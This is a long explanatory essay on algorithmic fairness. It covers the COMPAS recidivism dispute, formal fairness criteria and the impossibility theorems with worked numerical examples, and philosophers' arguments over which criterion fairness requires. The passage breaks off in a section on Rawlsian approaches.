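# Who should decide what counts as fair in AI systems: philosophers, auditors, lawmakers, the public and review panels

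## What are the rival fairness criteria, and why can they not all be met?

Banks, employers, hospitals and courts use software to make predictions about people, such as whether a borrower will repay, a patient has a disease or a defendant will commit another crime. The predictions are sometimes wrong, and the errors can affect one group more than another. Algorithmic fairness is the field that studies when such systems treat people fairly. Much of the work in this field is defining fairness criteria, which are precise conditions that a system's predictions or decisions must meet to count as fair. Most criteria compare protected groups, meaning people who share a trait, such as race or sex, on which law or morality forbids discrimination. Researchers have proposed dozens of criteria, and a system that meets one will often violate another.

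### The COMPAS dispute

The argument that made this conflict famous began in May 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016). The investigation examined COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. Its headline claim was that such software is biased against Black people.

ProPublica's companion article, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, describes the method. Broward County, Florida, used COMPAS mainly when deciding whether to release or detain people before trial. The reporters obtained the scores of defendants assessed there in 2013 and 2014, matched them to public criminal records, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the vendor, Northpointe, labels scores of 1 to 4 as low. ProPublica treated scores of 5 or more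 as "higher risk" because, according to Northpointe's guide for practitioners, medium and high scores draw more interest from supervision agencies.

Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had a higher-risk score. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had a low score.

Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. The company looked at how often defendants labelled higher-risk went on to reoffend. On ProPublica's own counts, 63% of the Black defendants with that label did, and 59% of the white ones, so the label meant nearly the same thing for both groups. COMPAS also ranked people about equally well in each group. The chance that it scored a randomly chosen reoffender above a randomly chosen non-reoffender was 62.5% for white defendants and 62.3%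 for Black defendants in ProPublica's analysis, and 69% and 67% in an earlier Northpointe study.

Both sides had their arithmetic right. To see how that can be, it helps to look at the confusion table, which sorts people by what the system predicted and what then happened. These are ProPublica's counts:

| | Low score | Higher-risk score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, did not reoffend | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
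| Black, reoffended | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
| White, did not reoffend | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
| White, reoffended | 461 | 505 | 966 |

The 805 and the 349 are false positives, people the tool flagged who did not reoffend. The 532 and the 461 are false negatives, reoffenders it missed. ProPublica used the rows to calculate the share of non-reoffenders who were flagged, which was 805 out of 1,795 Black defendants, or 45%. Northpointe used the columns to calculate how many people with a higher-risk score went on to reoffend. Among Black defendants, 1,369 out of 2,174 did, or 63%.

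Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reanalysed the Broward County data and found large differences in error rates between Black and white defendants even when only scores above 7 were counted. Some critics had proposed this cut-off because they thought ProPublica's was too low. She also found that the score was approximately calibrated, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate.

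### The criteria in words and formulas

To compare the criteria, let Y = 1 for a person who has the outcome (a "true case") and Y = 0 for a person who does not. Let Ŷ = 1 mean that the system flags or selects the person, let S be the score behind that decision, and let A be the person's group, a or b. The false positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0), is the probability that a person without the outcome is flagged. The false negative rate is P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1). The base rate p is the share of a group with Y = 1. In the Broward County data, it was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

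Demographic parity requires the system to select each group at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

COMPAS was far from demographic parity, giving higher-risk scores to 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white defendants. The criterion tends to serve the interest of a group that has had less than its share of something desirable, such as jobs or university places, and it is related to the impact ratio that bias auditors report. Chouldechova thinks it suits hiring and admissions but is hard to justify for predicting crime. It also has a loophole, which Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) illustrate in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning. They imagine a company that picks applicants from two groups at equal rates, but chooses carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. The company satisfies demographic parity, and the carelessly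 chosen group then builds up a bad track record.

Equalized odds takes the outcome into account. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, defined it as the condition that the prediction and the group are independent once one knows the true outcome:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and y = 1

This equalizes false positive rates when y = 0 and false negative rates when y = 1. It is close to the standard that ProPublica applied. It matters most to people who are misclassified, such as a defendant who is jailed but would have stayed out of trouble if released. Barocas and colleagues defend the criterion because it draws attention to who is harmed by misclassification.

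Equal opportunity keeps only half of equalized odds:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

When Y = 1 is something good, such as repaying a loan, this criterion protects qualified applicants, because people who would repay get loans at the same rate whatever their group. The meaning reverses when Y = 1 is something bad. In criminal justice, the person with the comparable complaint is the one who would not reoffend, and an equal false positive rate protects that person. *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions* (McNamara, 2019) gives the name to that version, so anyone comparing two fairness reports should check which outcome each one counts as positive.

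Predictive parity was Northpointe's standard. It conditions on the flag instead of the outcome:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = b)

The quantity on each side is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who are true cases. A judge or lender who has to act on a flag wants this number the same for everyone, because otherwise a flag is stronger evidence against some people than against others.

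Calibration within groups extends the idea from a single flag to the whole range of scores:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = b) = s, for every score s

Calibration requires that, of the people with a score of 0.7, 70% turn out to be true cases in each group. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) points out that without calibration, a decision-maker who knows that a 0.7 means different things for men and women has a clear incentive to treat them differently. Some definitions, including Chouldechova's, require only that people with the same score turn out to be true cases equally often in both groups, even if that frequency differs from the score. Calibration does not guarantee predictive parity at a given cut-off, because the scores above the cut-off may be distributed differently in the two groups.

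Calibration serves the people being scored as well as the person who relies on the score. Stewart (2022), in *Identity and the Limits of Fair Assessment*, considers people with a risk score of 0.8 of whom only half reoffend. The score is too harsh on them even if it is equally harsh in every group, and calibration rules this out. He also describes how calibration can amount to very little. A tool that gives every member of a group that group's base rate as a score is perfectly calibrated, but an innocent person from the high-rate group could reasonably object to it. Developers have another reason to like calibration. According to Barocas and colleagues, ordinary machine learning often produces roughly calibrated scores with no special effort, so requiring calibration might change very little in practice.

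All of these criteria concern groups. Individual fairness concerns pairs of people: those who are alike in relevant respects should receive like treatment. In the usual formal version, d(x, x′) measures how different two people are for the purpose at hand, M(x) is the system's (possibly random) treatment of a person, and D measures the distance between two treatments. The condition is

D(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ d(x, x′), for every pair of people x and x′

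This criterion applies when an applicant is rejected and a very similar applicant is accepted. The difficulty is choosing d, the measure of how similar two people are. Kleinberg and colleagues note that this measure is specific to the task and has to come from outside the mathematics, so somebody must first decide which differences between two people are relevant.

Counterfactual fairness turns on causes. A decision satisfies it if the same person would have received the same decision had their group been different:

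P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←b) = y | X = x, A = a), for every y and every other group b

Here X stands for everything else on record about the person, and Ŷ(A←b) is the prediction the system would have made had the person belonged to group b, with every consequence of that change taken into account. The criterion fits the complaint of someone who suspects they were denied a job because of their race or sex. Checking it requires a causal model of how group membership shapes a person's record, which people may disagree about, so a table of predictions and outcomes is not enough. Deleting race from the data is no substitute for meeting the criterion. Barocas and colleagues show that many innocuous features, each weakly related to group membership, can together identify the group with high accuracy.

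### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a system assesses two groups of 1,000 people. Half of group A are true cases (p = 50%), and a fifth of group B are (p = 20%). In each group, the system catches 80% of the true cases (a false negative rate of 20%), and 80% of the people it flags are true cases (a PPV of 80%). Because both rates are the same for the two groups, the system looks even-handed at first sight.

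| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 500 | 200 |
| True cases flagged | 400 | 160 |
| True cases missed | 100 | 40 |
| Everyone flagged | 500 | 200 |
| People wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| People who are not true cases | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A person in group A who is not a true case is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as such a person in group B. Nobody tuned the system to do this. The figure follows from an identity that Chouldechova put at the centre of her paper:

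FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

where FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. Counting is enough to derive it. In a group of N people there are pN true cases, and the system flags (1−FNR) × pN of them. For every true case among the flagged there are (1−PPV)/PPV people flagged by mistake, which in the example is 0.2/0.8, or one for every four. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives. Dividing by the (1−p)N people who could have been false positives gives the formula. For group A it yields 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, and for group B it yields 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05.

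The last two factors are the same for both groups, so the difference comes entirely from p/(1−p), the odds of being a true case. If the base rates don't change, the gap can close only if one of the other quantities differs between the groups. If the operator requires a 5% false positive rate and a PPV of 80% in group A, the system can make only 25 wrong flags there, and therefore only 100 right ones. It would then miss 400 true cases in group A instead of 100. If the operator instead keeps the catch rate at 80% and raises group B's false positive rate to 20%, the system wrongly flags another 120 people in group B, and only half of the flags there are right. Under demographic parity, a system that flags 350 people in each group must miss at least 150 true cases in A and wrongly flag at least 150 people in B, however good it is.

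The same identity applies to the COMPAS figures. Across all defendants in ProPublica's table, the PPV was 61.4% and the false negative rate was 37.4%. If both rates had been exactly the same for each race, the different base rates would still have produced false positive rates of about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. The observed gap, 45% against 23%, was somewhat wider, mainly because the tool missed a much smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders. A single cut-off on a calibrated score tends to have that effect because more of the group with the higher base rate scores above it.

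### The impossibility theorems

Chouldechova's result applies to yes-or-no classifications. If an instrument satisfies predictive parity at some cut-off and the base rates of the two groups differ, its false positive rates and false negative rates cannot both be equal across the groups at that cut-off. Perfect prediction is an exception. So is a system that never flags anyone wrongly but misses the same share of true cases in each group, because its PPV is 100% and its false positive rate is zero in both. A system that catches no true cases is also an exception. Nearly all real systems catch some true cases and raise some false alarms, so the theorem applies to them.

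Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a way of assigning scores can meet three conditions at once only if the two groups have equal base rates or the data permit perfect prediction, meaning that what is known about each person settles whether that person is a true case. The first condition is calibration within groups. The second, balance for the positive class, requires that true cases have the same average score in both groups. The third, balance for the negative class, requires the same of people who are not true cases. The two balance conditions extend the idea of equal error rates to scores.

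The proof is short enough to run on the example. Let x be the average score of people who are not true cases and y the average score of true cases. By the balance conditions, x and y are the same in both groups. By calibration, the average score in a group must equal its base rate, so

(1−p)x + py = p

This reduces to x + y = 1 for group A, where p = 0.5, and to 4x + y = 1 for group B, where p = 0.2. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 3x = 0, so x = 0 and y = 1. Every true case therefore scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical, and many pairs of x and y would solve them.

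This argument does not depend on how the scores were produced. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that it applies equally to human decision-makers, so a court that replaced its software with judges' estimates would face the same conflict.

Demographic parity conflicts with the others too. If a score is calibrated in both groups, its average in each group equals that group's base rate, so the averages differ whenever the base rates do. Demographic parity conflicts with equalized odds because, as McNamara proved, equalized odds makes the gap between the groups' selection rates equal to the gap between their base rates multiplied by the difference between the true and false positive rates. With base rates of 50% and 20%, and a system that flags 80% of true cases and 10% of everyone else, the selection rates must differ by 0.7 × 30, or 21 percentage points. The gap closes only if the system flags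 true cases and everyone else equally often, which makes its flags useless for prediction. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) combines these results into one statement about scores. When base rates differ, a useful but imperfect score can meet at most one of three criteria: demographic parity at every cut-off, equalized odds at every cut-off, and having the same meaning in both groups.

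Weaker versions of the criteria can sometimes be met together. The system in the worked example meets both equal opportunity and predictive parity. A system that flagged 200 people in each group, 160 of them correctly in each, would meet demographic parity and predictive parity, but it would miss 68% of the true cases in group A and 20% in group B. A claim that "fairness is impossible" is therefore incomplete unless it names the criteria.

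In the 1960s and 1970s, psychologists studying educational and employment tests proposed criteria similar to most of these. Richard Darlington gave a visual argument in 1971 that four of them were incompatible except in degenerate cases. Barocas and colleagues recount that machine learning researchers rediscovered this work decades later.

### What near misses and workarounds allow

Few practitioners need two error rates to match exactly, and Kleinberg and colleagues also proved a version of their theorem for criteria that hold only approximately. If the three conditions hold to within a small error ε, the data must come within f(ε) of either equal base rates or perfect prediction, where f(ε) shrinks to zero as ε does. When base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, the three conditions therefore cannot all be met arbitrarily closely. The theorem gives little guidance on whether they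 can all be met to within, say, five percentage points.

A model can often come close to meeting several fairness criteria at once if small differences between groups are allowed. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) added a tolerance for each measure to the equations and mapped which combinations of error rates remained possible. They then searched for actual models on five real datasets. With a small margin of error, they found many models that came close to equal false positive rates, equal false negative rates and equal PPV at once, even where base rates differed moderately. The range of possible combinations also tended to widen when the operator could select only a few people, as with a limited number of loans or interviews. In *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, Hsu, Nandy and colleagues (2022) built an optimization method that adjusts a finished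 model to bring it as close as possible to demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity together. In their experiments, it improved all three with little loss of performance.

The worked example is consistent with this. If group A had a base rate of 25% instead of 50%, its false positive rate would be 6.7% against group B's 5%, a gap that many people would tolerate. COMPAS had base rates only 12 points apart, but because its predictions were weak, equal PPV and equal miss rates would have left a gap of about 16 points in false positive rates. How much a tolerance helps therefore depends on accuracy as much as on the difference in base rates.

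Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, made that dependence exact. Their result covers scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole, though perhaps not within each group. For a yes-or-no outcome, add up the miscalibration between the groups and the two kinds of imbalance in scores, each with a suitable weight. The total always equals

(mean squared error of the score) × (group A's share of true cases − group A's share of everyone else)

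Elzayn and Goldin call this product the total unfairness budget. In the worked example, each flagged person's score is the overall share of true cases among flagged people, and each unflagged person's score is the overall share among unflagged people. The mean squared error of these scores is 0.118. Group A makes up 71% of the true cases and 38% of everyone else, so the budget is about 0.039. The unequal false positive rates account for about 0.016 of it. The other 0.023 comes from a difference among unflagged people, of whom 20% in group A are true cases but only 5% in group B. This difference is easy to overlook because predictive parity applies only to flagged people.

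It follows that adjusting a model without changing its accuracy can only move unfairness from one form to another. Lowering accuracy increases the total unfairness, and raising accuracy reduces it. When Elzayn and Goldin ran standard fairness methods on the COMPAS data, the methods that reduced one violation tended to increase another and to raise the sum. The identity treats violations in opposite directions as cancelling out, although this does not help the people affected by either, and it is explicitly presented as having no moral content.

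Some approaches avoid the theorems by changing the problem. One is to apply different criteria at different stages, keeping the scores calibrated and equalizing error rates only in the decisions based on them. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) credits this approach to Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar, who worked out when such scores exist. The operator may have to set a different cut-off for each group, which is open to objections. The 2026 paper also models people who change their behaviour in response to the rule, and proves that some rules then achieve both equal error rates and predictive parity. The proof shows only that such rules exist within a model, so a court or bank would need to know how people actually respond before relying on it.

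Calibration and balance can also be compatible when the outcome has more than two values. Elzayn and Goldin give an example in which the outcome is any number between 0 and 1, and the score is 0.75 if the outcome is in the upper half and 0.25 if it is in the lower half. Group membership depends only on the half, with one group making up 90% of the people in the upper half and 10% of those in the lower. The groups have different average outcomes and the score is imperfect, yet it is calibrated in both groups and perfectly balanced at every level of the outcome. The example is contrived, and the impossibility result still applies when one group's share rises or falls steadily with the outcome and predictions vary no more sharply than the outcomes themselves.

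The original theorems did not cover every conflict. Stewart showed that satisfying a criterion across one division of the population can make it impossible to satisfy the same criterion across another, so fairness between races may rule out fairness between the sexes. Even a tool that passes for race and for sex separately can fail for Black women. Smola and Smola proved that no finite checklist can certify a system as fair. Each criterion compares one feature of the two groups' data, and if the data differ at all, some further comparison will reveal the difference. This holds even with equal base rates. The result depends on a demanding standard, which counts any difference between the groups' data as potential unfairness, and many people would consider some of those differences harmless.

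None of these researchers uses the mathematics to rank the criteria. Kleinberg and colleagues say they make no recommendation about how to handle the conflicts, and Bell and colleagues describe the choice of a measure as a value judgment that should involve the people the system affects. Philosophers dispute whether this is a real moral conflict, since some of the criteria may not be requirements of fairness. An operator with the two groups above still has to decide whether to accept false positive rates of 20% and 5%, or to equalize them by missing 300 more true cases in group A. The proofs show that some such choice is unavoidable, but they don't determine who should make it.

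## Can philosophical argument settle which criterion is right?

The impossibility theorems create a moral dilemma only if fairness requires all of the conflicting criteria. If it does not require some of them, the conflict shrinks and may disappear. This possibility is the strongest reason to give philosophers a say in the choice. More data can show that two groups have different false positive rates, but not that the difference is unfair. Several philosophers have therefore tried to rule out some of the criteria, and the best-known attempt leaves only one.

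### The coin-flip argument

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, tests eleven criteria by looking for a plainly fair predictor that violates them. If a fair predictor can violate a criterion even once, that criterion is not necessary for fairness. Almost any real predictor of human behaviour is controversial, so Hedden invents one that predicts coin flips.

Everyone in a population receives a coin at random. The coins have different biases, and each is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. Each person is then randomly assigned to room A or room B. A predictor must predict whose coin will land heads ("heads people") and whose will land tails ("tails people"). It reads each person's label, uses that number as the risk score, and predicts heads if the number is above 0.5.

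It is hard to find anything unfair here. The predictor uses only the one relevant fact, not the room, and any other method would do worse on average.

Hedden then fills the rooms, supposing that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels predict. In room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75, and 9 of them turn out to be heads people. The other 8 have coins labelled 0.125, and 1 of them does. In room B, 10 people have coins labelled 0.6 (6 heads people) and 10 have coins labelled 0.4 (4 heads people). Half the people in each room are heads people, so the base rates are equal. The other measures all differ:

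| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of heads people | 0.6875 | 0.52 |
| Average score of tails people | 0.3125 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Share of heads predictions that are right | 75% | 60% |
| Share of tails predictions that are right | 87.5% | 60% |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Overall error rate | 20% | 40% |
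| Share predicted to be heads people | 60% | 50% |
| Predicted heads people per actual heads person | 1.2 | 1 |

Each row corresponds to a criterion that requires the two rooms to match. Only the eleventh, calibration within groups, is met, because 75% of the people with a score of 0.75 are heads people, and the other scores are just as accurate.

The differences arise because room A holds mostly clear cases, while every coin in room B is close to a toss-up. The predictor applies the same cut-off to everyone but makes more mistakes where the coins are harder to predict. Unequal base rates, which the impossibility theorems rely on, do not cause these differences.

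One could object that predictions about coins do no harm and so cannot be unfair, whatever their statistics. Hedden replies that this concedes his point that a predictor can violate the criteria and still be fair. He adds that if prizes and penalties were attached to the predictions, there would be plenty of luck but no unfairness to anyone because of their room.

Rooms also differ from races, because people have not been oppressed for being in room B and the room has no effect on the coin. Hedden accepts this and offers a second version, in which the predictor gives accurate risks for real behaviour, such as defaulting on a loan, and past injustice may have shaped the features it uses. If people then enter the two rooms at random, the same ten measures can differ between the rooms, and the predictor is still not unfair to anyone because of their room. Hedden deliberately limits this conclusion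 to the predictor itself, not the decisions that people base on it.

If Hedden is right, ProPublica's case against COMPAS did not rest on a requirement of fairness, since the coin predictor also violates equal false positive rates. His argument partly supports the tool's defenders. They relied on predictive parity, which the coin predictor violates, and on calibration, which it meets and COMPAS approximately met. A tool can be calibrated whatever the base rates are. The criteria would still conflict mathematically, but not as requirements of fairness.

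A fair predictor may still have bad effects. Hedden compares the problem to a congestion charge that takes a larger share of poor drivers' incomes. The best remedy may be to keep the charge and cut taxes for low earners. Similarly, a court could keep a calibrated score and set different cut-offs for different groups, or a legislature could reform criminal justice. Where no such remedy is feasible, Hedden thinks there is sometimes good reason to modify or abandon even a fair predictor. In *On the advantages of distinguishing between predictive and allocative fairness*, Beigang (2022) similarly distinguishes biased predictions from unjust allocations, and argues that this resolves some of the field's paradoxes.

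### Are unequal false positive rates unfair in themselves?

The coin case does not explain why so many people find unequal error rates unfair. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, tries to explain the intuition away with an example about grading. A teacher grades papers from two sections of a course, and each paper deserves either an A or a B. In section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In section 2, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1, 2 of them wrongly, and 20 Bs in section 2, 4 of them wrongly, so 80% of her Bs are right in each section. But 2 of the 20 students who deserved an A in section 1 get a B (10%), compared with 4 of the 10 in section 2 (40%).

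Filbert, one of those four, complains that being in section 2 made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long replies that Filbert can complain about the mistake but has no reason to wish he had been in section 1, where a B was just as likely to be wrong. Long argues that if a higher false positive rate gives nobody in a group a reason to prefer the other group, it gives nobody grounds to complain of unfairness. He also considers a teacher who grades section 1 more harshly, giving 12 Bs, 3 of them wrong. Section 1's false positive rate is then 15%, still far below section 2's, yet Filbert should be glad to be in section 2.

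Filbert might ask why his risk was the 20% that applies to all papers marked B, and not the 40% that applies to A papers in his section. Long replies that the teacher doesn't know which papers deserve an A. If decision-makers did know who deserved a benefit and could not give it to everyone, fairness would require equal odds, as in a lottery. When they don't know, they can only apply a consistent standard to the evidence. This answer is convincing if Filbert's paper would have received the same grade in either section. In that case, the higher error rate in section 2 must mean that its A papers were harder to tell from B papers, much as the coins in room B were harder to call.

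Long's second argument is that equalizing false positive rates seems attractive in the COMPAS case only because the group with the higher base rate is also the disadvantaged one. If scores are calibrated and base rates differ, a decision-maker can equalize these rates only by using different cut-offs for people with the same risk. In the COMPAS case, this would mean detaining fewer Black defendants or more white ones. But if a programme gave cash to defendants at high risk of rearrest, equal false positive rates would require a higher cut-off for Black defendants, so some of them would get nothing while white defendants with the same risk were paid.

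He would have decision-makers concentrate on the cut-off. In the simplest model, each of the four possible outcomes has a value: TP for detaining someone who would reoffend, FP for detaining someone who would not, TN for releasing someone who would not, and FN for releasing someone who would. Detention has the higher expected value when the risk exceeds

(TN − FP) / [(TN − FP) + (TP − FN)]

If needlessly detaining a person is four times as bad as releasing someone who reoffends, each compared with the correct decision, the cut-off is 4/5, or 0.8. The cut-off depends on how harmful each mistake is, not on the base rate. Long thinks pretrial detention may well be worse for Black defendants and their communities, which could justify a higher cut-off for them. Miscalibration is unfair on this account because it changes the cut-off without anyone deciding to. If a score of 8 meant an 80% risk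 for white defendants and 60% for Black ones, a judge who detained everyone scoring 8 or more would hold Black defendants to a harsher standard.

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman gives error rates a larger role. In a 2020 article in the *Virginia Law Review*, she separates what to believe about a person from what to do. According to Fleisher's *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, she holds that calibration bears on belief, while criteria such as equal false positive rates offer evidence about action. Hellman also looks at the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. A tool can produce more mistakes of one kind in order to avoid the other. If the ratio differs between groups, someone may have given their interests different weight. By ProPublica's counts, the ratio for COMPAS was 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants.

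In the coin case the ratio is 3 in room A and 1 in room B, although the predictor uses one cut-off for everyone. Hellman treats an unequal ratio only as possible evidence of unfairness, so the case does not refute that view. But it shows that the evidence can mislead, and an investigator would first have to check whether the groups differ in their base rates or in their number of borderline cases. Hellman and Long disagree less than they seem to. Long agrees that unequal false positive rates are a reason to scrutinize a decision process, since they can be a sign of miscalibration or of unjust differences in base rates. He also accepts that a high false positive rate can damage a whole community when many of its members go to jail needlessly. And he does not defend COMPAS, which predicts arrests. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, its scores overstate their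 risk of committing crimes.

### Does the coin case apply to people?

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, object that Hedden's predictor is unlike almost every predictor in use. One can learn a coin's bias by tossing it many times, but a court cannot release the same defendant a thousand times, so it estimates the risk from the records of similar people. They think this matters morally because people have some claim to be treated as individuals. Predictions from other people's data may still be justified, but they may have to meet extra conditions, and equal error rates could be among them. Viganò and colleagues compare Hedden's argument to the discovery of a healthy red whale, which would prove that whales in general need not be blue to be healthy, although some other kind of whale might still need to be blue.

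In this reply, Viganò and colleagues agree that the coin predictor is fair, and deny only that anything follows for tools like COMPAS. Fleisher answers with a case in which a factory makes the coins in batches. Every coin in a batch has the same bias, and the labels come from the past behaviour of other coins in the batch. The predictor now judges each coin by the record of others and still seems fair. However, the coins in a batch are identical, whereas two people with the same age and criminal record may be very different. The factory case therefore leaves out what makes such predictions about people objectionable. This difference between coins and people still does not prove that fairness requires equal error rates. Hertweck (2023), in a later summary of the paper, describes how to find the right criterion for a given context as an open question.

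The philosopher David Gray Grant goes further and defends equalized odds as a requirement, but he changes what counts as an error. He compares decisions with whether the person qualified for a certain treatment at the time, whereas the usual version compares predictions with what later happened. A defendant whose true risk was low enough for release was qualified for it, even if he then reoffended. Grant argues that fairness requires qualified people to face the same chance of a wrong decision whatever their group, and separately requires the same for unqualified people. He worries that disadvantage produces misleading evidence. Someone with few legal ways to earn a living may look like a high risk on paper but have no inclination to commit crimes.

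The coin case is not a counterexample to this version. Everyone with a label above 0.5 has a coin that favours heads, so the predictor classifies all 40 people correctly, and the error rate is zero in both rooms. In practice, though, an auditor can find out which defendants the police arrested again but not each defendant's true risk, so nobody can calculate the revised error rates from a table of outcomes. Grant accepts that a decision-maker may violate the requirement without being able to tell. His version also still conflicts with calibration in ordinary cases, so anyone who accepted both would face the dilemma again.

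### Is calibration required?

The coin case leaves calibration standing as a possible criterion, partly because of how Hedden built the case. A predictor that copies accurate labels is calibrated by design, so the case could never have counted against calibration. Hedden offers only a brief and tentative argument for calibration, which is that without it, the same score would be stronger evidence about members of one group than about members of another.

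Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that calibration does not give a score the same meaning for everyone. She imagines a tool that gives many people a score of 8. The predicted outcome occurs for 80% of the Black people and 80% of the white people with this score, so the tool is calibrated by race. It is also calibrated by age but not by sex, since the outcome occurs for 92.5% of the men and only 67.5% of the women. Emily, who has a score of 8, is white, female and 20 years old. Her probability of the outcome is 80% if judged by her race or her age alone, 67.5% by her sex, and 70% by all three together. A judge can use calibration by race to interpret Emily's score only if race is the right way to group her, and defenders of calibration have not argued that it is. Philosophers call the problem of choosing the right group the reference class problem.

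Real people belong to many groups, and only a perfect predictor is calibrated for all of them, so somebody has to choose the groups. This problem cannot arise in the coin case, where people have only a room and a coin, and the label gives the true chance. Hu leaves open whether calibration matters for some other reason.

Some miscalibrated systems also seem fair. In an example from Fleisher, a city has to decide which houses need lead paint removed. Removal is inexpensive, and missing a house could poison a child, so the city's system gives every house the maximum score of 10. Black homeowners are more likely to have lead paint, so a 10 means a higher risk for them than for white homeowners. The score is miscalibrated, but nobody has a reasonable complaint. Hedden could answer that the 10 is a decision to treat every house and is little evidence of how fair the city's predictions are. The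 example is a stronger objection to requiring calibration of every system in use.

Lippert-Rasmussen (2024), in *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness*, reaches a similar conclusion by considering ordinary hiring. People do not usually think that miscalibration in hiring is unfair bias, and he sees no reason to judge algorithms differently. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement*, take a middle position. They describe one case in which miscalibration between groups is unfair and another in which it is not, depending on how the scores affect the welfare of the people in each group.

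Calibration is not enough for fairness either. Benjamin Eva, another philosopher, describes a bank that scores applicants only by postcode to keep out Black borrowers, most of whom live in poorer areas. If Black and white residents of each area default at similar rates, the score is calibrated by race. Eva prefers base rate tracking, which requires the gap between two groups' average scores to equal the gap between their base rates. The coin predictor meets this criterion because the average score and the base rate are both 0.5 in each room. The lead-paint system does not, so Fleisher rejects base rate tracking as a requirement too.

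### A requirement, a sign or a constraint

Part of this disagreement arises because people use criteria in different ways. An investigator who calls a tool unfair because it violates a criterion, as ProPublica did, treats the criterion as necessary for fairness. A developer who trains a model to satisfy a criterion and then presents the model as fair treats the criterion as sufficient. Fleisher thinks the counterexamples show that both uses are mistaken. He proposes that a violation is evidence of unfairness, just as a suspect's fingerprints on a weapon are evidence of murder. A murderer may wear gloves, and someone may steal a weapon to frame its owner, but detectives are still right to look for fingerprints.

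How strongly violating a criterion counts as evidence of unfairness depends on what one would expect of a fair tool in that setting. Fleisher would expect calibration from a credit score that consumers use to judge their own ability to repay. If base rates differ between groups, he would also expect unequal false positive rates, so they would not concern him. He gives false positives more weight in pretrial detention, where they send people to jail needlessly. He counts the calibration of COMPAS as some evidence of fairness but thinks its unequal false positive rates could outweigh it. Those rates are also evidence of injustice outside the tool, such as biased policing and unequal economic opportunity.

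The distinction matters most when somebody tries to repair a tool. A developer could equalize false positive rates in COMPAS by raising white defendants' scores until the tool wrongly flagged enough of them, but Black defendants would gain nothing. Fleisher calls this news management, because it changes the evidence of unfairness without changing the cause. In the coin case, to raise the false positive rate in room A from 30% to 40%, the predictor would have to predict heads for about one person whose coin has a seven in eight chance of landing tails. Its predictions would be less accurate in room A and no better in room B. Imposing a criterion can help when it removes the cause, for instance when biased training data made the scores miscalibrated and the developer recalibrates them.

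A rival view, contextualism, holds that each criterion is necessary for fairness in some settings. For example, Loi, Herlitz and Heidari think that when a school offers cash to pupils who would otherwise drop out, fairness requires equal error rates for Black and white pupils. Fleisher imagines the same school deliberately directing more of the money to Black pupils to redress past wrongs. He judges this programme fair even though its error rates are unequal, but recognizes that opponents of affirmative action would disagree.

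Fleisher's own account has a similar limit. People need some idea of what a fair tool would do before they can treat a violation as evidence, and those with different ideas of fairness will interpret the same table differently.

### Deriving a criterion from a theory of justice

A theory of justice might supply that idea. Buijsman (2023), in *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*, starts from the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that social positions must be open to everyone under fair equality of opportunity, and that other inequalities must benefit the least advantaged (the difference principle). Buijsman uses the difference principle to identify the error that most harms the welfare of the worst-off. In lending, he thinks this is a false positive, a loan that the borrower cannot repay. In cancer diagnosis, it is probably a false negative, because delayed treatment can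 be deadly.

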